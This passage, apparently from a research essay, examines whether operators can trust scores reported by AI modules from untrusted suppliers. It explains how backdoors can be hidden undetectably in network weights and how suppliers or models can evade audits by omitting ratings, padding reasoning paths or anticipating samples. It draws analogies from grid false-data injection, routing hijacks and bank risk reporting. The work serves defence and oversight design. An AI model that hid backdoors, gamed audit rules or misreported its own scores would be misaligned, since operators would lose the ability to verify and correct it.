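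But it would only help an operator who hires a supplier just for computing power. Most suppliers also choose the training procedure or, like FlexOlmo's contributors, the data. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

Further training by the operator doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. The operator would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

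### How far the theorem reaches

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box result covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that it came without a test on any real architecture. The result is therefore much narrower than the common reading of the theorem, which is that nobody can find backdoors in modern models. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, but they rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to use.

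The cosine construction also has a weakness that was noticed only later. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the supplier's, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives the supplier no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction gives the supplier a provable advantage, and it works for deep networks. The first layer must compress the input with random weights and stay fixed during training, and later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The supplier again changes only the random numbers, this time in the first layer. Its key is a fixed change that it can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. Nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs with outputs that close. The researchers demonstrated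 this on small pictures of clothing.

The altered weights are hard, but not impossible, to detect even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the main term in the bound is √(100/10,000), or 0.1. Ignoring smaller factors, the best possible detector would correctly tell a single altered model from an honest one at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A supplier would have limited control over a score this way. It could make the module overlook the fixed change, but that matters only if the change turns a good candidate into a bad one.

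*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) supports the opposite conclusion for outside attackers who can plant a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples. If ordinary training can learn the backdoor's secret rule from those examples, a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

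Kaneko's result is reassuring if the supplier is honest and someone else has poisoned its data, but not if the supplier is a dishonest one, who also controls the weights and the random numbers. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the weights don't provide. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a removal method with the same limitation, since the defender must already have identified the trigger.

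### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al.) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none. The operator asks the module several random questions and uses the replies to work out the answer to the question that matters, instead of relying on the module's direct reply to it.

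A program that adds numbers on a ten-hour clock, where 9 + 8 gives 7, might be wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 3 + 4, an operator picks a random number, say 6. It asks for 3 + 6 and gets 9, asks for 4 − 6 and gets 8, and then asks for 9 + 8 and gets 7. It repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Only two of the ten possible random numbers, 0 and 4, make the operator ask for 3 + 4 itself, so an error on that question will not normally change the most common answer. With much larger numbers, the chance of a wrong result soon becomes tiny as the operator repeats the process.

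The same idea works for a score that should be a linear function of the input. Suppose the true score for an input is 10, but the supplier has built the module to return 99. The operator picks two random inputs on a straight line through the original, at distances of 8 and 10 from it, and the module scores them 26 and 30. The score rises by 2 per unit of distance, so at distance zero it should be 10. The operator repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates. Each random input, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range, so a module that is accurate on nearly all inputs will rarely score these wrongly.

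This protection doesn't assume the supplier is honest. The operator needs to know that the module is accurate on average, which the operator can test, and that the true scores follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that the protection works for linear functions, polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

Few scores in composed systems are so simple. The correct obstacle energy jumps where a path touches an obstacle, so an operator who extrapolated from random paths could miss the obstacle. The method also magnifies small errors. For a linear function of 1,000 variables, the basic version guarantees a result within 1 of the correct value only if the module is accurate to within 1/20,000 on nearly all inputs. Even then, the supplier can choose the result within that margin.

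Adding noise to the input and averaging the module's answers requires weaker assumptions about the scores but gives less protection. The 2022 paper showed that this method neutralises a backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. A supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or corrupt the scores for a whole neighbourhood of inputs so that the average is also false.

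### A check that measured the wrong quantity

A module can also mislead the operator without dishonesty if its score measures something other than what the operator thinks. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, found such a case in an investment agent he built to test auditing methods. The agent contains no language model and trades ten assets in a simulated market that switches between good times, stagnation and crisis.

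Each month, one module estimates the state of the market and another generates 512 scenarios for future returns. A checker accepts or rejects the scenarios. If it rejects three sets, the agent uses scenarios resampled from past returns instead. A solver then chooses the portfolio, partly by limiting the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. The agent can put at most 25% of its money into one asset and can trade only a limited amount each month.

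The checker was supposed to show that the estimate of this average loss was sound. It compared the estimate with the loss that actually followed, but one month's loss is very little evidence of the average loss in the worst months. Suppose the portfolio loses nothing in 95 months out of 100 and 20% in each of the other five. The correct estimate, 20%, differs from the actual loss by 19 points on average, while an estimate of zero differs by only one point. The checker's rule used a limit based on its last 60 comparisons, but a limit built from such differences can't show that the estimate is right.

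A proof that the checker ran correctly would not reveal this fault, because the arithmetic is correct. A better formula for the same comparison would not help either. Alzahrani cites a theorem that no scoring rule for this average alone makes the true value the best report, in the way the Brier score does for a probability. Such a rule does exist for the average together with the loss at which the worst 5% begins. Alzahrani proposes it as a repair but didn't test it.

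The retries weaken the check further. If a bad set of scenarios has a 10% chance of passing, three independent attempts give it a 27% chance. An operator can compensate by making each attempt stricter, but only if the test is valid.

Alzahrani then attacked the agent in several ways. The table gives averages over five simulated runs. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its variability, so higher is better.

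| Condition | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall in value | Decisions that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.56 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Checker bypassed | 0.55 | 9.9% | 0 |
| Agent's settings randomised | 0.50 | 12.4% | 0 |
| Estimate of the market's state reversed | 0.52 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Settings chosen to maximise trading | 0.83 | 16.7% | 0 |
| Comparison agent without a solver | 0.50 | 25.7% | 345 |

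When the checker was bypassed, the return was almost the same and the largest fall in value was slightly smaller, so an operator who watched only the results wouldn't have noticed. With five runs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In a separate comparison, the agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.41 without its checker and 0.56 with it, but the ratio's standard deviation between runs was 0.29, so the difference could easily be chance.

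The agent stayed within its action limits in all four attacks. The comparison agent, which set its portfolio directly, broke them in all 345 of its decisions. But the limits didn't stop the agent's risk from rising when an attacker chose settings to maximise trading. Its largest fall in value rose from 10.5% to 16.7%, even though every decision was within the limits.

Alzahrani didn't run a fifth attack, which would have targeted the component that enforces the limits. He also found that the agent rescales the solver's portfolio before using it, which could in principle break a limit. A check afterwards found no violations, but the design doesn't rule them out. The experiment therefore supports separate limits as a defence against bad scores only if attackers can't reach the component that enforces them.

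### Evidence that could settle the question

For ordinary requests, an operator can determine whether scores are truthful by comparing them with outcomes on a random sample, provided that the outcomes can reveal the quantity reported. This works for a confidence, but not for a tail average reported alone or an energy on an arbitrary scale. The operator can test the check itself by feeding it estimates known to be wrong. Alzahrani's joint rule would be a good first candidate for this test. The repair works if the rule rejects understated tail risks that the original checker accepts.

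More testing of this kind would not settle whether a module's scores are truthful on inputs that its supplier has chosen. A more useful experiment would be to plant false scores in some experts in a model like FlexOlmo, then give independent teams all the experts' weights without saying which were altered. If the teams reliably identified the altered experts, the white-box theorem would matter less in practice than its proof suggests. If they couldn't, an inspection that found no problems would be weak evidence that a module's scores are truthful, and operators would have to rely on controlling the module's inputs and limiting what its score can affect. In that case, the attack that Alzahrani left out would be the most important one to run.

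## Whether checks catch a supplier who expects them

An operator who can't rule out planted false scores by inspecting a module can still check some of the scores it reports. Supporters of sampling expect a modest number of checks to be enough because they assume that a dishonest supplier misreports often and behaves the same way under audit as in normal service. Guo and colleagues state both assumptions. They also exclude suppliers who would accept higher computing costs to cheat, although someone trying to steer a valuable decision might well accept them.

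### The chance of catching a false score

If a fraction f of a supplier's reports is false, a randomly chosen report is true with probability 1 − f. An operator who checks n reports at random therefore catches at least one false report with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of reports that are false | Chance of catching at least one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
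| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

When the share f is small, the operator needs about 3/f checks for a 95% chance of detection. *VeriLLM* (2025), which describes a network for checking model computations, gives the general formula. The operator needs ln(1/δ)/f checks to keep the chance of missing everything below δ.

The formula assumes that checking a false report always exposes it and that the supplier can't tell which reports will be checked. Suppose a supplier falsifies 1% of its reports but recognises nine checks out of ten and reports honestly on those. Only 30 of the 300 checks can then catch a false report, so the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 26%.

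Many operators would check a fixed share of requests instead of a fixed number. If that share is 1%, a supplier who sends 300 false reports has a 95% chance of being caught, while one who sends a single false report has a 1% chance. The total number of requests doesn't affect either figure.

### Why the sample should follow the stakes

Suppose an operator handles a million requests. A false score costs the operator $10,000 on each of the 100 requests that decide large contracts, and 10 cents on each of the rest. A supplier who falsifies 10,000 ordinary scores does $1,000 of damage, while one who falsifies a single contract score does $10,000. If the operator checks 300 requests at random, it has a 95% chance of catching the first supplier and a 0.03% chance of catching the second.

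The operator can do much better with the same 300 checks by examining all 100 contract scores and spreading the other 200 over the ordinary requests. It is then certain to catch the second supplier and still has an 87% chance of catching the first. To do this, it has to judge the stakes from information that the supplier doesn't control, such as the size of the contract.

The operator could also wait for the scores, recompute the result without each module in turn, and check the reports whose removal changes it. But this test can miss a false report that omits a warning, because removing the report may not change the result. In the robot planner, the obstacle module should give the blocked path C an energy of 5. If it reports 1 for all three paths, leaving it out makes no difference, so the operator would not check it, even though the false report raises path C's probability from 1% to 38%.

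### When the report decides what gets checked

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied the same weakness in models' explanations. In their set-up, a language model answers a question and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In a hiring question, for example, the parts include the candidates' identities and punctuality. To check a rating, a verifier changes the rated part of the input three times and records how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its rating and that frequency.

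This penalty is a version of the Brier score, so the model does best by rating honestly if the verifier chooses what to check without looking at the ratings. But each check requires extra calls to the model, and a verifier with a limited budget might prefer to check mainly the parts the model rates highly. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing checks this way rewards the model for leaving things out.

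Suppose a part has a true influence of 0.5. Three trials can only give a result of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an honest rating of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.083 when the verifier checks it. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a false rating of 0 is never checked and has no loss. If the verifier ignores the ratings when choosing what to check, a false rating of 0 has an average loss of 0.333 per check, four times that of an honest rating.

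The researchers first had software calculate the most profitable ratings for 4,000 cases, made up of 800 questions answered by each of five models.

| How the verifier chooses what to check | Truthful ratings | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% of ratings falsely set to 0 |
| In proportion to the ratings, with a bonus for each reported part it checks | 36.5% | 63.1% of ratings too high |
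| Independently of the ratings | 100% | None |
| 10% of the budget independently, the rest in proportion | About 98% | Little |

The 63.1% in the first row makes proportional auditing look better than it was. The bonus led the software to inflate the same share of ratings, all for parts that had no influence and should have been rated 0. The software therefore seems to have hidden nearly every part that mattered under plain proportional auditing.

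The 10% floor worked about equally well with two other proper scoring rules, but it won't always be enough. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the independent share above which honest ratings score better than rating everything 0. That share is 25% for an input with two parts that each have an influence of 0.5, using three trials per check. With 30 trials per check, it falls to about 3%, because the results are less noisy and honest ratings lose less.

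The real models followed these incentives less reliably than the software. Each model chose from a menu of reports that included a truthful report and one with every rating set to 0. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose the all-zero report under proportional auditing and the truthful one under independent auditing. But the prompt told them to pick the highest reward shown, so this mostly tests whether they can follow an instruction. When the prompt described the audit rule without the rewards, the models chose the truthful report much less often, even under independent auditing. In games with repeated feedback, proportional auditing produced more omissions, but Zhang and colleagues treat this only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

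Current models may therefore fail to exploit a bad audit rule on their own, but a supplier can calculate the best report itself and train or prompt its module to give it.

### When the supplier can run the audit first

A supplier can also evade a check by running it before sending the report. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows this for services that make several separate attempts at a question, return the most common answer, and charge for each attempt, called a reasoning path. The provider gains by reporting more paths than it needed. An obvious safeguard is to make the provider publish a rule for when to stop and show the user every answer in order.

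Suppose the rule is to stop once any answer has appeared twice. An honest run that gives 7 and then 7 ends after two paths. A dishonest provider can generate another path, get 5, and report the sequence 7, 5, 7. The model did produce all three answers, and an honest run could have produced them in that order, so the user can't prove that the provider added a path.

Qiu and colleagues then consider a much better-informed auditor, who knows the stopping rule, the provider's method of cheating and the probability of each answer. The auditor calculates how many times more likely the reported sequence is if the provider cheated than if it was honest, and flags the sequence if this ratio is 10 or more. This threshold falsely flags at most 10% of honest sequences. But the provider can calculate the same ratio and stop adding paths before it reaches 10, so the auditor would never catch it, even by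 checking 300 sequences one by one.

The provider gained most on hard questions, where the two leading answers are almost equally common. With a small Llama model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the provider added an average of 101 paths per question. The median was 5, so a few questions accounted for most of the overcharging. On easier school mathematics, the median was 0. Qiu and colleagues drew the answers from stored collections instead of testing live services, so the figures show only how much a provider could overcharge.

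They describe the padded sequences as statistically indistinguishable from honest ones, which is true only in the sense that no single sequence provides enough evidence for the auditor's test. The limit of 10 is also cautious, and a sharper test might catch some of the sequences.

The auditor can do better by combining evidence from many questions. If four sequences each have a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 16, which is above the limit. The provider can still stay below the limit by cheating less often, so combining evidence restricts overcharging but doesn't end it.

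Access to the computation would be more effective. Trusted hardware or a proof could show that the provider applied the stopping rule to the answers in the order they arrived, although Qiu and colleagues warn that this may be difficult or impossible for proprietary models. An operator who has the weights could choose a random seed for each path, as Token-DiFR does for each text. The seed would largely determine each path's answer, so rerunning a few paths would probably reveal a changed order.

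### Hiding the audit

A supplier can't prepare for a check that it doesn't recognise. Cai and colleagues warn that dishonest suppliers, like Bruckner's filtering supplier, may behave well only on benchmark questions. Some carmakers similarly programmed their cars to pollute less during emissions tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to keep suppliers from recognising its checks by using prompts that resemble those of real users and sending each one only once.

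An operator who can check scores without the supplier's help can do better than sending test requests by checking a random sample of real requests after the supplier has answered them. The supplier then has to decide whether to falsify a score before anyone has chosen the sample. This method suits the second view if the operator has the weights, the third if it has a competent judge, and the fourth if it can find out whether the answers were right. In each case, the supplier can still gamble that one false report will escape detection.

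### Committing before the sample is drawn

If the weights are private, the supplier has to take part in the check and will learn which requests or steps the auditor has chosen. It must therefore fix its account of the computation before it learns this. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, apply this idea within a single answer. The supplier divides the model's computation into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them before the auditor chooses which chunks the supplier must prove.

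The auditor's choice of which chunks to check must not depend only on data from the supplier. Some systems derive the sample from the supplier's commitment, which lets the supplier try different commitments until the sample misses the false chunks. Lim and Yong demonstrated this on GPT-2 with two false chunks among 25. Even when the sample covered ten chunks, the attack took an average of three attempts, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

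To prevent this, the auditor has to record exactly one commitment per request and then supply a fresh random number, or use a public random number from a source and time fixed in advance. The auditor also needs a rule for suppliers who stop responding after seeing an unfavourable sample, who could otherwise avoid every damaging check by claiming a technical fault.

*VeriLLM* uses the same order to keep its checkers honest. Checkers commit to their verdicts before a random draw decides which of their numbers they must reveal, so a checker who skipped the work can't fill in only those numbers.

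Commitment stops a supplier from adjusting its account to the sample, but it doesn't make a small sample more likely to include a rare falsehood. Lim and Yong's largest test used a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, divided into 163 chunks. The supplier always had to prove two of them, and the auditor picked three of the other 161. If one of those 161 chunks were false, the sample would have a 1.9% chance of including it. If the supplier falsified one of them in every request, the auditor would need 160 independent audits for a 95% chance of catching it. Lim and Yong, who work for a company that plans to use the protocol, acknowledge this limit.

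Supporters of the first view have a stronger reply, which is to demand a full proof of every valuable score. Checking them all leaves no sample for the supplier to anticipate, and it is practical if valuable scores are rare.

### Making penalties match the rarity of checks

A large enough penalty can deter a supplier even when checks are rare. If the operator audits a share a of requests and an audit exposes a false report with probability p, cheating loses money on average when the penalty is more than 1/(a × p) times the gain. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the penalty must be more than 53.7 times the gain if the operator audits every request, and more than 537 times if it audits one in ten. With one-in-ten audits, the penalty for a false score worth $10,000 would have to be over $5 million. The random outcome audits in Zhou and colleagues' mechanism follow the same logic.

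Some published results make deterrence look much easier. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found that checking one randomly chosen claim from an agent's explanation worked about as well as checking all four. But a one-in-four chance of inspection is a strong deterrent, so the result is little evidence about checks that catch one false report in 10,000. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a paid inference service, argues that cheating loses money on average at any reasonable rate of challenges, because a supplier who fails a formal challenge forfeits money from a deposit.

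Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, dispute this reasoning for services that take only part of the deposit. Suppose a supplier gains 1 per round by cheating, the operator detects the cheating 1% of the time, and each detection costs the supplier 20% of its current deposit. With a deposit of 500, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.2 × 500 = 1, which equals the gain. After one detection, the deposit is 400 and the expected penalty is 0.8, so cheating becomes profitable, and each further detection makes it more profitable.

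Shang and colleagues calculate that cheating would raise a supplier's income by 5.4–8.2% under *EigenAI*'s rules and by 2.6–3.9% under *VeriLLM*'s. These figures assume that deposits are only just large enough to deter a single act of cheating, so a service with larger deposits would be safer. In the example above, a supplier with a 95% chance of staying in business from one round to the next would need a deposit at least 3.8% larger. This extra amount grows without limit as suppliers expect to stay longer. A service that takes the whole deposit the first time it detects cheating doesn't need the extra amount.

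Even then, the supplier can't lose more than its deposit unless the operator can recover money in court. A $500 deposit won't deter a supplier who stands to gain $10,000 from one false score. Very large penalties also hurt honest suppliers when a check gives a false alarm. Penalties therefore work best against suppliers who cheat to save a little on every request, and sampling also catches these suppliers most easily.

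### An experiment that would settle it

The existing studies either calculate the best way to cheat or describe the incentives to a model in a prompt. Neither method shows how often a supplier with real money at stake would falsify scores, or on which requests.

In a direct test, organisers would pay several teams to run modules in a working composed system. Each team would know the audit rule and could earn more by falsifying scores, with the largest gains on a few valuable requests. A separate team would audit them on a fixed budget. In one version it would send test requests, and in another it would check a selection of requests the modules had already answered. The organisers would vary the size of the penalties. Afterwards, they would rerun every request to find all the false scores, including those the auditors missed. Rerunning a million requests of 500 tokens each would probably cost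 a few thousand dollars at the prices Karvonen and colleagues gave.

If the teams cheated often, and as often on test requests as on real ones, the sampling view's assumptions would hold and a few hundred checks would usually be enough. If they answered test requests honestly but often cheated on real ones, operators could keep sampling but would have to draw the sample from real requests. Sampling would work worst if the teams sent only a handful of false scores, all on the most valuable requests. Operators would then have to check every score on those requests, or limit how much any one of those scores could decide.

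## False reports in power grids, internet routing, bank regulation and car emissions tests

Nobody has run that experiment with AI modules, but engineers and regulators have dealt with false reports in older systems for decades. Power grids rely on remote meters, and internet routing relies on networks' reports of what they can reach. Bank regulators use banks' own estimates of risk, and car regulators used a test that the car's software could recognise. False reports led to a different remedy in each of the four systems.

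### Power grids and readings that agree

A grid's control centre collects readings from meters in many substations and works out the most likely state of the whole grid from them. This is called state estimation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use its simplest form:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading, based on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The grid has more meters than unknowns, so the control centre picks the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings. It then checks the residuals, the differences between the actual readings and those that x̂ would produce. If the residuals are larger overall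 than ordinary meter errors would usually make them, the software raises an alarm and searches for the bad meter.

Suppose two meters measure the same flow and both read 10. If someone raises one reading to 14, the best estimate is 12 and each reading differs from it by 2, which may set off the alarm. If someone raises both readings to 14, the estimate is 14 and both readings match it, so the alarm does not go off.

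Liu, Ning and Reiter first published the general version of this trick in 2009. An attacker picks any change c in the grid's state and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals, (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), equal the old ones, z − Hx̂. So if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. The false readings are what untampered meters would have sent if the grid's state had really changed by c.

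The attacker can succeed by falsifying only some of the meters. Suppose two lines leave a substation carrying 10 and 6 megawatts, and a third meter shows a total of 16. To make the first line appear to carry 14, the attacker changes the first reading to 14 and the total to 20, and leaves the second reading unchanged. With three meters and two unknowns, an attacker who controls any two meters can carry out some attack of this kind. In general, Liu and colleagues prove that an attack always exists if there are fewer uncompromised meters than unknowns, but compromising far fewer meters is often enough. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually set one chosen unknown to a false value by compromising ten of them.

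Such an attack is hard to carry out. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance, and tamper with meters that are often in guarded substations. The equation above also simplifies real power flows, which are nonlinear. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, a 2026 survey, notes that the nonlinearity helps the operator, because an undetectable attack then requires knowing the operator's estimate, which outsiders can rarely obtain.

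The nonlinearity gave less protection than expected in a test on commercial control software. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) used a simulated network of 14 substations and tried to falsify the flow on one line. When they changed only that reading, the software detected and removed it once the error exceeded about 30 megawatts. When they changed seven readings from five substations together, they could add 150 megawatts to the line's nominal flow of 260 without triggering a bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the software could no longer compute an estimate.

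Teixeira and colleagues calculated the false readings from a simplified linear model that ignored the grid's current state, but they assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of the network and entered the readings directly into the software's database. The software also simulates equipment failures to warn of possible overloads. The false readings raised the number of these warnings from 2 to 27, which could lead an operator to correct a problem that didn't exist.

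In theory, an operator can detect these attacks by protecting enough meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient. The operator has to protect one meter in the example with two identical meters and two in the example with three. The large test grid has roughly 300 unknowns, so its operator would have to protect about 300 of the 1,122 meters, or find another way to verify some of the unknowns.

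In January 2020 the US energy regulator approved a narrower standard, set out in FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-012-1* (2020). It makes grid companies protect real-time data from disclosure and tampering as it travels over the links between control centres. The regulator also found that the standard did not require companies to keep those links working. The revised version, NERC's *CIP-012-2*, adds that requirement and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

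Neither version covers the path from a meter to its first control centre. Someone can therefore still falsify a reading at a substation, and the false reading will then be fully protected as it travels between control centres. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) describes an attack on the earlier part of the path. In an electric company's test laboratory, the researchers manipulated the traffic of several controllers at once, so that the operator's screen showed a consistent but false picture, and caused a blackout in the test system. They argue that only cryptographic protection of the channel would prevent this. Such protection would not help if the meter itself produced the false reading.

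A serious recent attack in Europe took a different form, which makes it hard to judge how well the standard works. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), they damaged the controllers that connect the sites to the grid operator, so the operator could no longer control the sites remotely, although the farms kept generating. An attempt to wipe the computers of a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses failed. The report describes destruction and lost communication rather than falsified readings, and an attacker who only wants to do damage doesn't need to know H.

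The grid case supports the third view's independent scoring, but agreement between parts is evidence only if nobody can falsify them together. If one supplier built five modules, their agreement on a score adds little, and one measurement that the supplier can't alter may be worth more than four of those modules' scores. The grid case also gives the first view some support, since signed readings would stop tampering in transit.

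The physical laws represented in H determine how a grid's readings must fit together, so an attacker has to change several of them by exactly the right amounts to avoid detection. No known equation relates one module's confidence to another's in the same way. The operator of a composed system therefore has no residual test of similar precision, and one module can often report a false but plausible number even when every other module reports accurately.

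### Internet routing and signed origins

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach and through which other networks, and the neighbours pass this on. The basic protocol has no way of checking whether an announcement is true, so a network that falsely announces a block of addresses as its own can attract traffic meant for the real holder.

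In 2018, attackers used this to steal cryptocurrency. As Ayuda.la's *RPKI in Latin America* recounts, they spent about two hours diverting traffic meant for Amazon's domain name service, which translates website names into addresses. By answering those requests themselves, the attackers could send users of a wallet site to a copy of it. Amazon's servers worked properly throughout, but other networks had accepted a false claim about where those servers were.

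The main remedy is a system of certificates called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains that the holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement is valid if it matches a statement and invalid if it contradicts one. If nobody has signed a statement for the block, the result is "not found", and networks normally accept the announcement.

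Coverage has grown quickly. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the organisation that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives these figures for routes using the older and more common type of address in February 2026:

| Result of the check | Share of routes worldwide |
|---|---|
| Valid | 60.3% |
| Not found | 37.7% |
| Invalid | 2.0% |

The valid share had risen by about six percentage points in a year. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a separate count for 29 June 2026, when signed statements covered 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 announced blocks (67.4%). China had one of the main gaps in coverage early in the year, but Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage there has risen from 4% to 81% since April.

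Many networks sign statements without checking anyone else's. Only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points are on networks that reject invalid announcements. Signing is easy and carries little risk, whereas a network that starts rejecting announcements may cut its customers off from legitimate sites. Most invalid announcements worldwide come from mismatched network numbers, which APNIC treats as a record-keeping problem. A network that rejects all invalid announcements therefore blocks many honest mistakes along with any attacks.

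The system protects more of the internet than that 26.6% suggests, because a few large networks carry traffic for many others. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* reports that invalid routes reached at most half of the networks in a public collection of routing data, and often far fewer, mainly because the largest backbone providers reject them. A check at a central point can thus protect many parties that do no checking themselves.

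A valid certificate covers only the origin of a route. Suppose network A holds a block of addresses and has signed a statement for it. If network M announces the block as its own, any network that checks will reject the announcement. But if M falsely claims a direct connection to A, the announcement names the right origin and passes the check, and M may still attract the traffic. Honest mistakes can also pass. AVSISP, a small network provider, points out that a route can have a legitimate origin even if a network passed it on to neighbours that should never have received it.

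To help close this gap, networks can publish a newer type of record listing the providers they buy connections from, which lets others recognise some impossible paths. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such records for only about 0.5% of networks, so path checking in 2026 is roughly as far along as origin checking was in its first years.

Routing is the best practical precedent for the first view. Thousands of organisations that don't trust each other have adopted a cryptographic check that blocks a common kind of false report. But the certificate only establishes who may make a claim, so attackers can falsify the part of the claim that nobody has signed. Similarly, if an operator accepts a proof that the agreed model ran but doesn't check that the proof covers the reported confidence, a module could still report a false confidence.

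Adoption has been slow, and while more than a third of routes have no certificate, a network can't reject them without losing access to much of the internet. An operator who wants proofs from suppliers will face the same difficulty until most of them can provide one. If the operator accepts scores without proofs in the meantime, a dishonest supplier can leave the proof out.

False reports are easier to police in internet routing than in composed AI systems, for two reasons. Registries record who holds each block of addresses, so there is a correct record to compare an announcement with, but no registry can list the right confidence for an answer. False announcements also have to spread to be useful, so the real holder and outside observers can see them, whereas a module can send a false score to one operator without anyone else seeing it.

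### Banks that calculate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their own capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Each loan gets a weight based on its risk, and under the international rules known as Basel, a bank needs capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted total. A €100 loan needs €8 of capital at a risk weight of 100% and €4 at a weight of 50%.

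Small banks usually take the weights from a standard table. Large banks may calculate them with their own models, which estimate, among other things, how likely each borrower is to default. The regulator approves the model, but the bank supplies the estimates and needs less capital if they are low. A module is in a similar position if it reports its own confidence and gets more work when the number is high.

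*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines the result in Germany, using data on individual loans. Banks there did not all move to the model-based approach at once, so the researchers could compare loans under the two approaches. According to the working-paper version, the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. With a gap of that size, if a bank expected 1% of a group of borrowers to default, 1.5% to 2% would do so.

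An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also compares loans that banks made under each approach. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates but significantly lower risk weights. They also carried higher interest rates. The low risk weights are therefore hard to explain as an honest mistake, because a bank that believed these loans were safer would have had little reason to charge more for them. The final version adds that banks with more to gain underreported risk more.

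A supervisor who looked at one bank could easily have missed this. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and predicts that 1% will default in a year. If 15 default instead of 10, the bank can blame bad luck, since there would be 15 or more defaults about 8% of the time even if the prediction were accurate. Defaults also tend to cluster in recessions, which makes the excuse more plausible. The German researchers could see the pattern because they had data on many loans under two sets of rules, but an operator with records from only one module can't make that comparison.

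The main remedy limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's risk-weighted total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The European Union is phasing in the floor, which began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026, and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain has postponed its start to January 2027. The table shows the effect on a bank whose total under the standard approach is €100.

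| Total from the bank's own models | Capital with the 55% floor | Capital with the 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| €90 | €7.20 | €7.20 |
| €72.50 | €5.80 | €5.80 |
| €60 | €4.80 | €5.80 |
| €50 | €4.40 | €5.80 |

With the full floor, a bank gains nothing by pushing its total from €72.50 down to €50, but the floor doesn't ensure true reports, since a bank whose honest total is €90 can still save €1.40 by reporting €72.50. The floor also charges an honest bank with a real total of €60 as if its loans were riskier, just as a cap on confidence stops a module from reporting genuine certainty. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, cautious estimates for one group of loans can mask a very low estimate for another.

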